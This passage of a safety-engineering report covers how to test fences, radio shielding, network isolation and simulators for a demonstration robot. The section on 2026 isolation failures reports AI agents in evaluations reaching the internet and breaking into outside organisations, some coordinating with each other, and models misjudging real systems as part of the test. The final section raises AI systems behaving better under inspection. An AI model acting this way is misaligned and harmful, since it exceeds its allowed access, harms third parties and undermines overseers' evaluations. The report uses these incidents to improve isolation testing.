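4. The cowl cracked, the three latches that held its halves together gave way, and large pieces tore off.
5. Part of one latch hit the side of the aircraft near a window in row 14. The window came out and the cabin lost pressure.

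One passenger died and eight had minor injuries. The crew landed in Philadelphia about 17 minutes after the blade broke.

A piece of the engine's cover broke the window, so a test only of whether the case could catch a blade would not have revealed the danger. After the accident, Boeing found that the cowl was more likely to fail when a blade struck near six o'clock, because that position was close to the fitting. No American or European rule required manufacturers to look for such critical positions when they designed the parts around the engine.

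The NTSB concluded that nobody could have predicted these events from the results of CFM's tests and Boeing's analyses. That finding is fair to the engineers, who used the best modelling tools of the 1990s, but it covers only the tests they ran. A test that released a blade at six o'clock, with the real cowl in place, might have revealed the problem. The investigators recommended that engine and aircraft manufacturers work together to analyse every critical impact position, and that Boeing redesign the cowl.

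They also described work on the blades themselves. CFM had developed more sensitive inspections for cracks after a similar failure in 2016, on an aircraft that landed safely. By August 2019 these inspections had found cracked blades in 15 engines, and removing a cracked blade prevents the impact.

### The Tianlong-3 ground firing

Another barrier failed at its connection to the machine. On 30 June 2024 the Chinese company Space Pioneer fired the nine first-stage engines of its large Tianlong-3 rocket at a test site in Gongyi, in central China. A stand was supposed to hold the rocket on the ground while the engines ran.

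According to the company's announcement, the engines reached a thrust of 820 tonnes, and then the structure joining the rocket to the stand failed. The rocket took off. After its onboard computer shut down the engines, the rocket came down in the hills about 1.5 km away and broke apart. The company reported no casualties and said that people nearby had left beforehand.

The stand was a restraint, like a tether on a walking robot, and it failed at its weakest part, the joint. The announcement did not explain why the joint gave way, so the accident is better evidence for inspecting joints than for any particular design change. It also shows the value of a second barrier that works differently and does not rely on the first. When the stand failed, distance still protected people because the company had emptied the surrounding area.

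The same problem can arise with a much smaller load. Suppose the developer hangs the 35 kg robot from a ceiling hook by a safety rope, sees that the hook holds, and counts the rope as tested. That test applies only the robot's weight, 35 × 9.81, or about 343 newtons (N). In a real fall, the robot might drop 0.3 m before the rope tightens and another 0.1 m as the rope stretches to stop it. Gravity does 343 × 0.4, or about 137 J, of work over that distance, and the rope has to absorb it all in the last 0.1 m, which takes an average force of about 1,370 N. If the rope stretches like a spring, the force peaks at twice that, about 2,750 N, or eight times the load in the test.

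### Testing the fence

A passed test is evidence about the barrier only at the point struck, under the load applied, and as it was installed. Each of these can differ on the day of the demonstration, so the developer has to account for them when planning the fence test.

The robot carries 70 J when it charges at full speed and releases up to 206 J when it falls, so if it trips as it reaches the fence, those two sources can deliver at most 276 J. The developer can apply the same energy without the robot by swinging a 35 kg weight into the fence on a rope from a height of 276 ÷ (35 × 9.81), or 0.8 m. A sandbag spreads the blow over the mesh, whereas the robot's metal foot concentrates it in one spot, so the developer should repeat the test with a steel end the size of the foot.

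The robot's legs may keep pushing against the fence after the initial impact. With rubber feet on a dry floor, a robot can push sideways with a force roughly equal to its weight. A fence on loose feet might withstand the impact and then slide or tip over, so the developer should also pull on the fence steadily with at least 343 N.

**Place.** The middle of a panel is the obvious spot to hit, and it may be the strongest, since the mesh can bend there and absorb the energy. The developer should also strike:

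- Beside a post, where the mesh cannot bend much.
- At the gate latch.
- Along the bottom edge, where a fallen robot might push underneath.
- At a height of 0.83 m, where the head would land in the fall worked out above.

After each impact, someone should check the visitors' side of the fence for clips, bolts and pieces of latch. An impact could throw these parts at visitors, and the fatal object on flight 1380 was part of a latch.

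The developer should test the fence in the bay, on the floor that visitors will stand on. If a supplier tested the same model with its posts bolted into concrete, that result does not apply to a fence standing on carpet with weighted feet. If the test bends a panel, the developer has to replace it with an identical one, fixed in the same way. If someone later moves a panel to bring in a camera, the developer needs to check its fixings again.

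The developer should decide what counts as a pass before the first blow. A reasonable rule would pass the fence if the gate stays shut, nothing comes loose, and the mesh bulges outwards by less than the gap between the fence and the visitors. If the mesh bulges by 0.3 m, a visitor leaning on it will be hit even though the fence has held. A second, lighter barrier 1 m further out would keep visitors clear of the mesh.

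### How well barriers work

Accidents like these may give a distorted picture, because barriers that work rarely make the news. A fence's strength also does not depend on the robot's software, so the developer can check in an afternoon, with a weight and a rope, whether the fence withstands 276 J at its weakest point.

Practical experience also supports guarded cells. ISO describes the walking and hand speeds in ISO 13855 as proven in practice. Human-shaped robots have also worked in cells. Agility Robotics, an American company, put its Digit robots to regular commercial work in 2024 at a warehouse near Atlanta run by the logistics company GXO. Its robots have since worked more than 65,000 hours in North American warehouses and factories, according to InfoCity's *Представлен Digit 5* (2026). This shows that companies can get useful work out of such robots while keeping people away from them.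 The figure is weaker evidence of safety, because it comes without a record of injuries or of how often barriers held when robots fell against them.

Agility now wants its robots to work without a fence. Its next model, Digit 5, weighs 129 kg and stands 1.81 m tall, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*, and is designed to share a floor with people. When someone comes close, a separate safety controller can make the robot move aside, stop or sit down. Sitting down reduces the danger from a fall because the robot has less far to drop. The first customers should receive Digit 5 in the first half of 2027, so there is no record yet of how well these responses work in ordinary use.

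The company's reason for the change is convenience. Pras Velagapudi, its chief technology officer, told reporters that a cage is impractical when the robot has to work in aisles that people also use. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) expects several companies to make the same move within 18 months, although the standards are not ready for it. He also warns that a polished demonstration shows only what a robot can do in ideal conditions. A warehouse may have good reason to accept some of that uncertainty for a robot that can move around freely. A demonstration robot that walks around a bay for 20 minutes does not need to share an aisle with anyone, so its developer loses little by keeping the fence.

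## Radio shielding, network isolation and what leaves the room anyway

Unlike a fence, the room's shielding blocks radio waves. It keeps a stranger outside from sending the robot commands by radio and keeps the robot's software from reaching other machines the same way. How much protection it gives depends on the room's weakest point and on whether the robot has any other connection to the outside.

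### How a metal room weakens radio waves

A radio wave is a changing electric and magnetic field. When it meets a sheet of metal, it pushes the metal's electrons back and forth, and their movement creates a second field that largely cancels the first one on the far side. The metal reflects most of the wave, and the rest fades as it travels through. High frequencies fade over a shorter distance than low ones, so even kitchen foil is thick enough to block Wi-Fi. Steady magnetic fields pass through most metals, so a compass still works in an aluminium room.

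Engineers call a metal enclosure of this kind a Faraday cage, after Michael Faraday, who built one in 1836. The walls can be mesh if the holes are much smaller than the wavelength, which is about 12.5 cm for Wi-Fi at 2.4 GHz.

Shielding effectiveness compares the power a receiver picks up without the enclosure and with it, in decibels (dB):

Shielding effectiveness = 10 × log₁₀(power without ÷ power with)

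Every 10 dB of shielding divides the power that gets through by ten, so 20 dB divides it by 100 and 80 dB by 100 million. Percentages can make a weak shield look strong, since one that blocks 99.9% of the power provides only 30 dB.

### Doors, vents and cables

The power that leaks through each part of a room adds up, so the worst part largely determines the total. Suppose the walls alone would give 100 dB of shielding, the vents 85 dB and the door 80 dB. Together they give 78.8 dB. If the builder improves the walls to 120 dB, the room's shielding is still 78.8 dB.

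The length of a gap in the shielding affects leakage more than its width. Even a very thin slit leaks strongly once it is about half a wavelength long, or 6 cm at 2.4 GHz. Shielded doors therefore have springy metal strips that press against the frame along every edge, and a bent strip or a patch of paint can open a slit that nobody notices.

Air can pass through a honeycomb panel of narrow metal tubes, but radio waves with a wavelength much greater than the tubes' width fade quickly inside them. The reduction is roughly 80 dB if each tube is three times as long as it is wide.

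A metal cable picks up radio waves inside the room and re-emits them outside unless the builder fits a filter where the cable passes through the wall. A glass fibre does not conduct radio waves, so it can run through a narrow tube in the wall without weakening the shielding. But the fibre can also connect the robot to the internet, so a room can have a full 80 dB of shielding while the robot inside it is online.

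### Measuring the room

The usual method for measuring a shielded room is IEEE 299, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. It covers enclosures at least 2 m across, normally at frequencies from 9 kHz to 18 GHz. In outline, the tester:

1. Sets up a transmitting and a receiving antenna a fixed distance apart, with no wall between them, and records the received power.
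2. Puts one antenna outside the room and the other inside, with the wall between them, and records the power again.
3. Takes the difference in decibels as the shielding at that place and frequency.
4. Repeats the measurement at the door, seams, vents and cable entries, and at the other frequencies that matter.

The standard specifies how to test the room, but the room's owner decides what result counts as a pass. A certificate that gives only "80 dB" is therefore not much use, because the developer also needs to know the frequencies and places the tester chose, the date, and which cables were in place. If the film crew has since run a new video cable through the wall, someone should measure that spot again. A radio-frequency rating also does not cover every physical channel through which a signal could leave the room.

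### The robot's radio signal

Suppose the hypothetical robot has an ordinary 2.4 GHz transmitter and someone is listening 10 m away, outside the room. Radio engineers give power in dBm, or decibels relative to one milliwatt, so they can add gains and subtract losses. The robot transmits at 20 dBm (100 milliwatts). At this frequency the wavelength is 0.125 m, so over 10 m in the open the signal loses 20 × log₁₀(4π × 10 ÷ 0.125), or about 60 dB.

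| | Door shut | Door ajar |
|---|---|---|
| Transmitter | 20 dBm | 20 dBm |
| Loss over 10 m | −60 dB | −60 dB |
| Shielding | −80 dB | −20 dB |
| Power at the receiver | −120 dBm | −60 dBm |

With the door shut, the signal is too weak for an ordinary link. It is around 80 times weaker than the background noise in a standard Wi-Fi channel, which is about −101 dBm even in a perfect receiver. Some radios designed for very slow messages can still pick up signals that weak, so the developer should also check what kinds of radio the robot carries.

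With the door ajar, the signal is a million times stronger than with it closed, which is enough for a good Wi-Fi link. Propping the door open for a latecomer therefore removes most of the shielding, though nothing in the room looks or sounds different.

The shielding also blocks signals that the staff want. If an operator outside has a wireless stop button, the shielding weakens its signal as much as it weakens the robot's. The button might work throughout a rehearsal with the door open, then fail when staff shut the door for the demonstration. The same goes for a wireless monitor in a control room. The robot must therefore treat the loss of the signal as a command to stop. If it waits half a second after losing the signal before it begins to stop, it walks another metre at full speed, on top of the 2 m it already needs to stop.

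The shielding does not stop visitors' phones from connecting to the robot, because the phones and the robot are both inside it. The phones cannot reach a mobile network from there, so the room needs a wired telephone for emergency calls.

### When isolation failed in 2026

Network isolation means that no data can pass between the machine's computers and the outside, whether by radio, cable or fibre. Developers often assume a system is isolated because they set it up to be. In 2026, several AI companies found that evaluations they believed to be isolated had been connected to the internet.

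OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July during tests of their hacking skills. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had "tested and validated" the sandbox and believed that the agents had no internet access and that most of them could not communicate with one another. But the sandboxes had access to a shared internal service for installing software, which had its own connection to the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly separate agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

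According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's technical report, the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent get internet access that it should not have had. On 4 July, agents crashed the shared service by overloading it. Staff treated this as a security incident, removed exposed credentials, rebuilt the service and restarted the evaluations, but the leaders responsible did not know about the agents' messages. Agents were back online by 8 July. A security alert on 19 July led to an investigation, which connected the agents to Hugging Face the next day. Hugging Face had already disclosed the break-in.

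The evidence for what the agents did is fairly strong. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI with access to more than a thousand full transcripts. But they relied heavily on AI tools to read them, which they described as often unreliable, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They did not examine how OpenAI had handled the warnings, so that information comes from the company itself, although a company has little reason to invent its own mistakes.

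OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models had internet access during the tests because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the test environments. The instructions for each test stated that the model had no such access, and Anthropic's staff believed this too. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time of publication had not noticed the intrusions.

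Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes the internet access as "unintentionally made available". Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI and Meta also reached outside organisations during tests with Irregular. Irregular emphasised that this was not a "sandbox escape". The distinction made no difference to the organisations whose systems the models entered, but it matters for the remedy, because stronger isolation software does not help if someone leaves a connection open.

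Anthropic's first count of incidents was too low. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, its staff found a group of runs that their search had missed. These included a fourth incident, from January, about six months before anyone noticed the problem. On 9 September Anthropic reported that it had since searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. METR agreed to investigate all four incidents.

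In July, Anthropic said that the models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the exercise. By September it had revised this explanation, concluding that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence that the systems were real. Telling a model that it is offline therefore does not isolate it, and may give it a reason to mistake real systems for part of the exercise.

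METR (2026) also scanned its own evaluations and said on 31 August that it had no evidence of agents hacking anyone outside. It called this an initial scan, and Anthropic's first scan had missed an incident.

In one test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 model internet access. The model tried to attack a real software project and failed, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Because the access was deliberate, the test is better evidence of how a model may behave when it has a connection than of how connections get left open.

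### What carries over to a machine

The systems in these incidents were all software agents whose task was to break into computers, and they ran without the usual safeguards. The incidents therefore do not show that a walking robot would try to get online.

The testers' mistakes are easier to repeat with a robot. They trusted a description of the set-up, which in some cases another company had built. The failures also gave no visible sign, because an open network connection, unlike a missing fence panel, looks the same as a closed one. If the robot is online without the developer knowing, an outsider might send it commands, or an automatic update might replace the tested software.

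Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside testers to verify isolation before every evaluation and monitor each run as it happens. It also advises them to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement that there is no access may be false.

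For the robot, the developer could test the isolation like this:

1. List every possible connection, including Wi-Fi, Bluetooth, any mobile-phone modem, the charging dock, the technician's laptop and the video cable. For each device on the list, write down what else it connects to.
2. Remove whatever the show does not need. Nobody can switch on a modem by mistake if it is no longer in the robot.
3. From the robot's own computer, try to reach a test server outside through each connection that remains.
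4. Open one connection on purpose and try again, to make sure that the test can detect a connection.
5. Record all network traffic during a full rehearsal, and ask someone who did not set up the network to read the record.
6. Repeat the third step on the day, after the last change to the equipment.

The developer should do the third step with the room's door open as well as shut. With the door shut, the shielding may hide a modem that is still switched on, and the robot will appear to be offline until someone opens the door.

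Even a careful test covers only the connections on the list, and OpenAI had tested its sandbox too. Someone with the authority to stop the show should watch the network while it runs. OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The robot's show lasts only 20 minutes, so the operator should stop it at the first connection that nobody can explain.

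### Outputs that leave by design

Some things have to leave the room for the machine to be worth running. American nuclear engineers sometimes deliberately released radioactive gas from test tunnels so they could recover their equipment. An AI-run laboratory sends things out as part of its normal work.

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, and the software uses the result to choose the next one. The laboratory's outputs may include samples, finished products, data and advice. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for these laboratories, starts from a problem it calls the "Syntax-to-Safety Gap". An AI model can write a procedure that the equipment accepts as valid but that is dangerous to carry out, for example because it mixes chemicals that react to release a toxic gas.

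The framework combines several safeguards. The laboratory's staff first define the conditions in which the system may operate, such as maximum temperatures, chemicals that must not meet, and areas that a robot arm must not enter. A separate safety layer then checks the AI's plans against these limits. Each operation goes through six steps:

1. The AI requests a change and records its reasons.
2. The system reserves the equipment and reads the sensors.
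3. It simulates the whole operation, including the stages between start and finish.
4. It checks the simulated results against the limits.
5. It carries out the operation, and stops if the sensors differ too much from the prediction.
6. It confirms that the result matches the request.

A failed check or a fault during the operation cancels it. The fourth step is only as good as the simulation in the third.

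During the operation, a further controller can correct the AI's commands. It uses a control barrier function, a formula for how fast the system may approach a limit. For a heated vessel, a simple version is:

Fastest allowed heating = γ × (temperature limit − current temperature)

The constant γ (gamma) sets how cautious the controller is. Suppose the limit is 80°C and γ is 0.1 per minute. The vessel may then heat up by at most 1°C per minute at 70°C, and by at most 0.2°C per minute at 78°C. At 70°C, the controller would reduce a command from the AI for 3°C per minute to 1°C per minute, but leave a command for 0.5°C per minute unchanged.

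This works only if the equipment has enough control over the temperature and the controller has accurate sensors. If a reaction produces heat faster than the cooler can remove it, the vessel will pass 80°C whatever the formula allows.

Human oversight is another safeguard. *Safe-SDL* describes six levels of autonomy, from an AI that only advises to one that works alone, a level the paper considers out of reach for now. A laboratory gives its system more freedom after a record of safe operation, typically hundreds of runs, and takes it away after an incident. Osprey, an existing system that the framework draws on, requires a person to approve each plan before it reaches the hardware. Approval is less effective if the person has too much to read, and *Safe-SDL* warns that people watching a constant stream of data become less alert.

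These safeguards control what the equipment does. A perfectly run experiment can still produce a vial that harms someone in another building, so each kind of output needs its own check before it leaves:

| Output | What could go wrong outside | A check before it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | The vial contains something more reactive than the label states | A person analyses it with an instrument that the AI does not control |
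| Product | A part breaks under a load that the laboratory never applied | Staff test parts from the same batch until they break |
| Data | A recording reveals private information, or a wrong result misleads other researchers | A person checks the files against a list of what may leave, and someone repeats the important results |
| Advice | Someone follows a procedure with different equipment | A specialist reviews it for the place and scale where people will use it |

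Advice is the hardest to check, because the harm happens where the laboratory has no control. Suppose the AI recommends a reaction that gives off heat, which the laboratory runs safely in a 10 ml flask and a factory then tries in a 10-litre vessel of the same shape. The larger vessel produces 1,000 times as much heat but has only 100 times the surface, so each square centimetre has to get rid of ten times as much. Instructions that were safe in the laboratory might therefore cause a fire in the factory.

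Although a laboratory can ask for a vial back, it cannot recall advice that people have copied and passed on, so it has to complete its checks before it releases anything. Anthropic is previewing a Model Hardware Standard with a first group of research laboratories and manufacturers. The standard is a shared specification for AI agents that operate physical devices. If more agents operate devices this way, laboratories will have more outputs to check, and checking by hand may become the slowest part of the work.

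The walking robot makes no samples or products, but its cameras may record 40 visitors. The developer should decide before the show who may keep those recordings. If the robot continues to learn during the show, its updated model is also an output. The developer should not copy that model to other robots until it has passed the same tests as the old one.

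## Checking whether the simulation matches the real machine

The developer's other reason for calling the show safe was that the simulations went well. A simulator is a program that calculates how the robot would move and what its sensors would report. Before its results can support any claim about the real robot, the developer has to answer three questions:

- Does the program calculate what its authors meant it to calculate? Engineers call this check verification.
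- Do its results agree with measurements of the real robot? This is validation.
- Do they still agree in the conditions of this demonstration, with its own floor, lighting and visitors?

The developer can verify the simulator without a robot, for example by dropping a simulated ball from 1.2 m and checking that it lands after 0.49 seconds, as the formula for free fall predicts. The length of the time step also needs checking, because a simulator calculates motion in short jumps. A hand moving at 4 m/s covers 2 cm in a step of 5 milliseconds. If the program looks for contact only at the end of each step, the hand can pass through a fence wire 4 mm thick. The developer should halve the step and run the same test again. If the results change much, the original step was too long.

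To validate the simulation, the developer records the real robot's commands and movements during a walk, a stop and a fall, then gives the simulated robot the same commands and compares the movements. It is best to decide beforehand how large a difference is acceptable, and to keep some recordings out of the tuning. If someone adjusts the simulated friction until the stopping distance matches a recording, that match does not show that the simulation is accurate.

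### Where robot simulators go wrong

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, attribute the simulation-to-reality gap to differences in appearance, such as lighting and texture, and to errors in modelling physics, such as contact and friction. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* says that developers must also check simulated delays, human behaviour and part failures against physical results. It warns that a simulator can look realistic and still give wrong estimates of risk.

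Contact is hard to calculate because the forces on a landing foot rise and fall within milliseconds and depend on how the rubber sole deforms. Many simulators simplify this by letting the foot sink slightly into the floor and then pushing it out again. A simulated floor also usually has the same friction everywhere, while the real one may have a dusty corner or a taped-down cable.

Delay matters most for a machine that has to balance. The invented robot's centre of mass is 0.7 m above the floor. Once the robot is toppling freely about its feet, its lean grows by a factor of e^(t/τ) in t seconds, where τ is √(0.7 ÷ 9.81), or about 0.27 seconds. If the real robot reacts 0.1 seconds later than the simulated one, its lean is about 1.45 times as large when the correction begins, so a robot that always recovers in the simulator may fall over in the bay.

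Simulated sensor data is often too clean because it leaves out camera flashes and glare from a clear screen. People are harder to simulate than sensors. A simulated visitor typically follows a script, but a real one may step back when the robot approaches, or wave at it, and the robot may respond to the wave.

Omissions in a simulator are harder to notice than errors. If the simulator has no model of the battery's chemistry, the simulated battery will never catch fire, however many runs are made, and the lack of fires is no evidence about the real battery. The model used for the Castle Bravo nuclear test left out the reactions of lithium-7, so running it more often would not have revealed the extra energy. The developer should mark every hazard on the robot's hazard list that the simulator cannot produce, because simulated runs cannot support any claim about those hazards.

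### Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5, a European rocket, swerved off course and broke up at a height of about 3,700 m. An inquiry board led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions published its findings that July.

Two identical units measured the Ariane 5 rocket's motion for its flight computer. The engineers had taken the design and much of the software from the earlier Ariane 4. The software converted a number related to horizontal speed into a format with a maximum value of 32,767. The number had stayed within that limit on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed about five times as fast.

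1. About 37 seconds after the main engine ignited, the number exceeded the limit. The backup unit shut down, and the active unit did the same a moment later.
2. The active unit sent out diagnostic data, which the flight computer treated as flight data.
3. The computer swivelled the engine nozzles as far as they would go, to correct a deviation that had not happened.
4. The rocket turned sharply against the airflow, which tore it apart and triggered its self-destruct system.

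On Ariane 5, the calculation that failed had no purpose after lift-off.

The engineers had simulated the flight many times, but with a software model in place of the measuring units, and the model did not reproduce the faulty conversion. The supplier had tested the real units, but not on Ariane 5's trajectory, which the specification left out. The engineers made both choices because the units had a good record on Ariane 4 and were technically awkward to connect to the simulation. But the board concluded that the supplier could have exposed the fault by feeding a real unit signals that imitated the new trajectory. After the accident, investigators reproduced the failure by running the units' software with the actual trajectory.

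The robot's developer can avoid the same gap by connecting the robot's own computer, with the software it will run at the show, to the simulator. Engineers call this a hardware-in-the-loop test. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* rates such tests as strong on timing and on how parts work together, which ordinary simulation covers only partly. The computer should run the show's planned routine at its planned speeds.

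### NASA's procedure

NASA has a general procedure for deciding how far to trust a simulation. GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards, traces it to the investigation of the space shuttle Columbia's loss in 2003. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers had used a tool built for debris hundreds of times smaller to estimate the damage from a piece of insulating foam. The tool predicted serious damage to the heat-resistant tiles, but the engineers discounted the result, partly because the tool usually overestimated damage. The fatal hole was in the front edge of the wing, which was made of a different material from the tiles.

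The current edition, NASA-STD-7009B, is NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024). According to Validas' *What Is NASA-STD-7009B?*, a guide by a software company, it has 43 requirements, which engineers can adapt to the risk of relying on the results. The robot's developer could apply its approach like this:

1. Write down what the simulation is for. "Estimate how often the robot comes within half a metre of the fence" is a use that someone can check. "Show that the robot is safe" is too vague.
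2. Judge how much harm a wrong answer could do, and how far the decision depends on it. With a fence that has withstood 276 J at its weakest points, a wrong estimate of how often the robot charges matters much less than it would with a rope.
3. Record where the data came from, what the simulator leaves out, and the range of conditions it is meant to cover.
4. Verify the program, then validate it against measurements within that range.
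5. Vary the friction, delay and mass within the limits of what the developer has measured, and see how much the results change.
6. Rate the evidence and report the ratings together with the results.

The ratings run from 0 to 4 and fall into two groups. ESRD, which sells engineering software, says one group covers what the model can do and the other covers the results it gave. At level 0, according to Validas, there is not enough evidence to judge. At level 4 for validation, every output agrees well with data from the real system across its full range of operation. The developer's 3,000 clean runs would rate close to 0 for validation until someone compared them with measurements.

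A rating is a ranking, not a probability, and a developer can reach it by judging generously. A NASA handbook for software engineers quotes a plainer rule from an earlier edition of the standard, which may be more useful. It requires people to document whatever they did, and to state clearly if they did nothing. A reader can then see that nobody measured the friction. NASA (2026) has since added guidance on applying the standard to AI models.

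Car makers will soon face similar demands. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first worldwide rules for fully driverless vehicles, which require validated virtual test environments, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News (2026) describes the credibility criteria for virtual tools as strict. The rules do not cover laboratory robots, but a developer who offers simulated runs as evidence should expect to be asked whether the simulator matches the real machine.

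### How well simulated success predicts real success

To test a simulator, researchers usually run several learned controllers, called policies, on the same tasks in the simulator and on a real robot, then calculate the correlation between the two sets of success rates. A correlation of 1 means that real success rises exactly in line with simulated success, and 0 means that there is no such relationship. The correlation does not show whether the success rates themselves match, since it would still be 1 even if simulated success were always 15 percentage points too low.

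Success rates in simulation often correlate strongly with those on real robots. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) compared five policies that picked objects out of clutter, using 295 real runs in all and 1,000 simulated runs per policy. The policies ranked in the same order in simulation as in reality, with a correlation of 0.79. *DREAM* (2026) found correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 on two tasks, but tested only three policies. Its simulated success rates were mostly 7 to 14 percentage points below the real rates.

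How well a simulation matches the real robot depends partly on the task. *X2Real* (2026) reports a correlation between simulated and real results of 0.96 for general handling tasks, and 0.84 once tasks that needed precision were included. Even when the success rates looked similar, the movements could differ. The real robot put a spoon in a bowl on the first try, while the simulated one could need several attempts. Counting only successes would miss these extra movements, which may be what matters for a robot near visitors.

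None of these figures measures safety. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MANIGUARD*, measured it separately. They ran three policies on a robot arm with two tasks: taking an object from a cluttered table without dropping or toppling anything, and opening a drawer without knocking things over. In the changed scenes, they altered the target object's appearance or moved the objects. Each policy did 30 simulated and 30 real runs in each setting. Adding up their counts for the three policies gives:

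| Task | Scene | Unsafe runs in simulation | Unsafe runs on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluttered table | Familiar | 0 of 90 | 4 of 90 |
| Cluttered table | Changed | 0 of 90 | 53 of 90 |
| Drawer | Familiar | 27 of 90 | 29 of 90 |
| Drawer | Changed | 19 of 90 | 37 of 90 |

Simulated and real task success had a correlation of 0.91 across the twelve combinations of policy, task and scene, but the correlation for unsafe runs was only 0.09. The results for cluttered tables are worrying. In the wider study, four trained policies did 3,300 simulated runs on such tables without a single violation, which suggests that the simulated scenes made violations very unlikely whatever the policy did.

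The comparison is small, with one physical scene for each task, and the researchers matched the real scenes to the simulated ones only roughly. An operator judged safety in the real runs, while a program judged it in the simulator. These differences might explain part of the gap between 0 and 53, but probably not all of it. The simulator did reproduce some kinds of accident. For example, one policy knocked an object over before opening the drawer, both in simulation and on the robot. The developer can therefore treat a simulated accident as a warning, but should not use the simulator to estimate the real accident rate.

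### Simulators that learn from video

Some newer simulators, called world models, are video models trained on recordings of robots. They predict what the cameras will show after each command, without using equations of motion. The policy chooses its next movement from the predicted pictures. Researchers who use a world model don't have to build every object and surface by hand.

Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) tested a simulator based on the Veo video model at Google DeepMind, as reported in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*. They compared eight versions of a policy on five tasks for a two-armed robot, and the whole study used more than 1,600 real trials. The simulator ranked the versions well but predicted lower success than the robot achieved. In one video, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. Each simulated run lasted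 only eight seconds, while the hypothetical demonstration in this report lasts 20 minutes.

Some learned simulators overrate a robot's performance, and others underrate it. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that existing models tended to show failed grasps as successes. Its own model reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 points to 7.1. In *PrimeSim* (2026), a comparison model underrated the three best policies by 12 to 18 points. Both papers measured error against a conventional simulator, so their figures don't account for that simulator's own errors. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) used real robots as the standard and reports an average error of only 2.4 points.

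*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, also points out that when another AI model scores a learned simulator's predictions, it can score a correctly predicted failure as a success. According to *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misjudge one that gets into new situations or exploits a flaw in the simulator. A developer who retrains the robot's policy should therefore check the simulator against the real robot again, using the new policy.

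### Correcting the estimate with paired trials

If a simulator is wrong by a consistent amount, the developer can measure the error and correct for it. Badithela and colleagues do this with paired trials. For each real run, they set up a simulated run with the same object in the same place and record both results. The basic formula is:

Corrected success = simulated success over all runs + average of (real result − simulated result) over the pairs

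A success counts as 1 and a failure as 0.

For the invented robot, the developer first needs a stricter score, because a "clean" run could include a charge that stopped just short of the fence. A run now succeeds only if the robot completes its routine and stays at least half a metre from the fence. Suppose the developer repeats the 3,000 simulated runs with the slower arms, and 95% succeed. In 30 paired trials, the robot succeeds 29 times in the simulator and 25 times in the bay. The average difference is (25 − 29) ÷ 30, or −0.133, so the corrected estimate is:

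0.95 − 0.133 = 0.817, or about 82%

Suppose the two results disagreed in only four pairs, each time with a success in the simulator and a failure in the bay. The differences then have a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 0.34. Dividing that by √30 gives 0.062, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 12 points, so the true success rate is probably between 70% and 94%.

The totals alone do not determine the margin. If the one run that failed in the simulator had succeeded in the bay, with the totals unchanged, there would have been six disagreements, five in one direction and one in the other. The estimate would still be 82%, but the margin would grow to 15 points.

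The calculation relies on several assumptions:

- The developer chose the 30 starting conditions at random from those used in the 3,000 runs. If a technician picked easy ones, the correction is probably too small.
- Those conditions resemble the show. Pairs from an empty room give a corrected estimate for an empty room.
- The software, the speed limits and the scoring stayed the same, and no run affected the next. A motor that heats up over an afternoon would break this assumption.
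- Thirty pairs are enough for the usual formula for the margin. With only four disagreements, it is rough. Badithela and colleagues use a method that stays valid for small samples.

The simulator adds little precision here. Without it, 25 successes in 30 real runs give an estimate of 83%, with a margin of about 13 points. The developer would need about 36 real runs to reduce the margin to 12 points, so the 3,000 simulated runs replace about six real ones.

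Badithela and colleagues found similar savings. They used about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a photograph. For a policy that put objects on a plate, the correlation between paired real and simulated results was 0.72. With 60 pairs and 700 extra simulated runs, the confidence interval narrowed from 18.7 points wide to 16, and the method saved over 25% of the real trials. For a second policy, the correlation was 0.59 and the method saved just over 20%.

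When they left out the hardest of that policy's four starting positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulator saved nothing. The simulator's results distinguished a hard position from an easy one but did not predict which of the easy runs would fail. A developer whose robot nearly always succeeds has much the same problem, since the few remaining failures are the ones that matter.

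The correction also applies only to the average. If a hazard is missing from the simulator and does not occur in the 30 real runs, the 82% does not account for it either. Improving the simulator's physics does not change how many clean runs are needed to rule out a rare accident, because that number is a matter of statistics.

### Whether an AI system can recognise a test

Unlike a steel beam, a learned system might behave better during an inspection, because its behaviour depends on what it senses and tests often look different from ordinary use.

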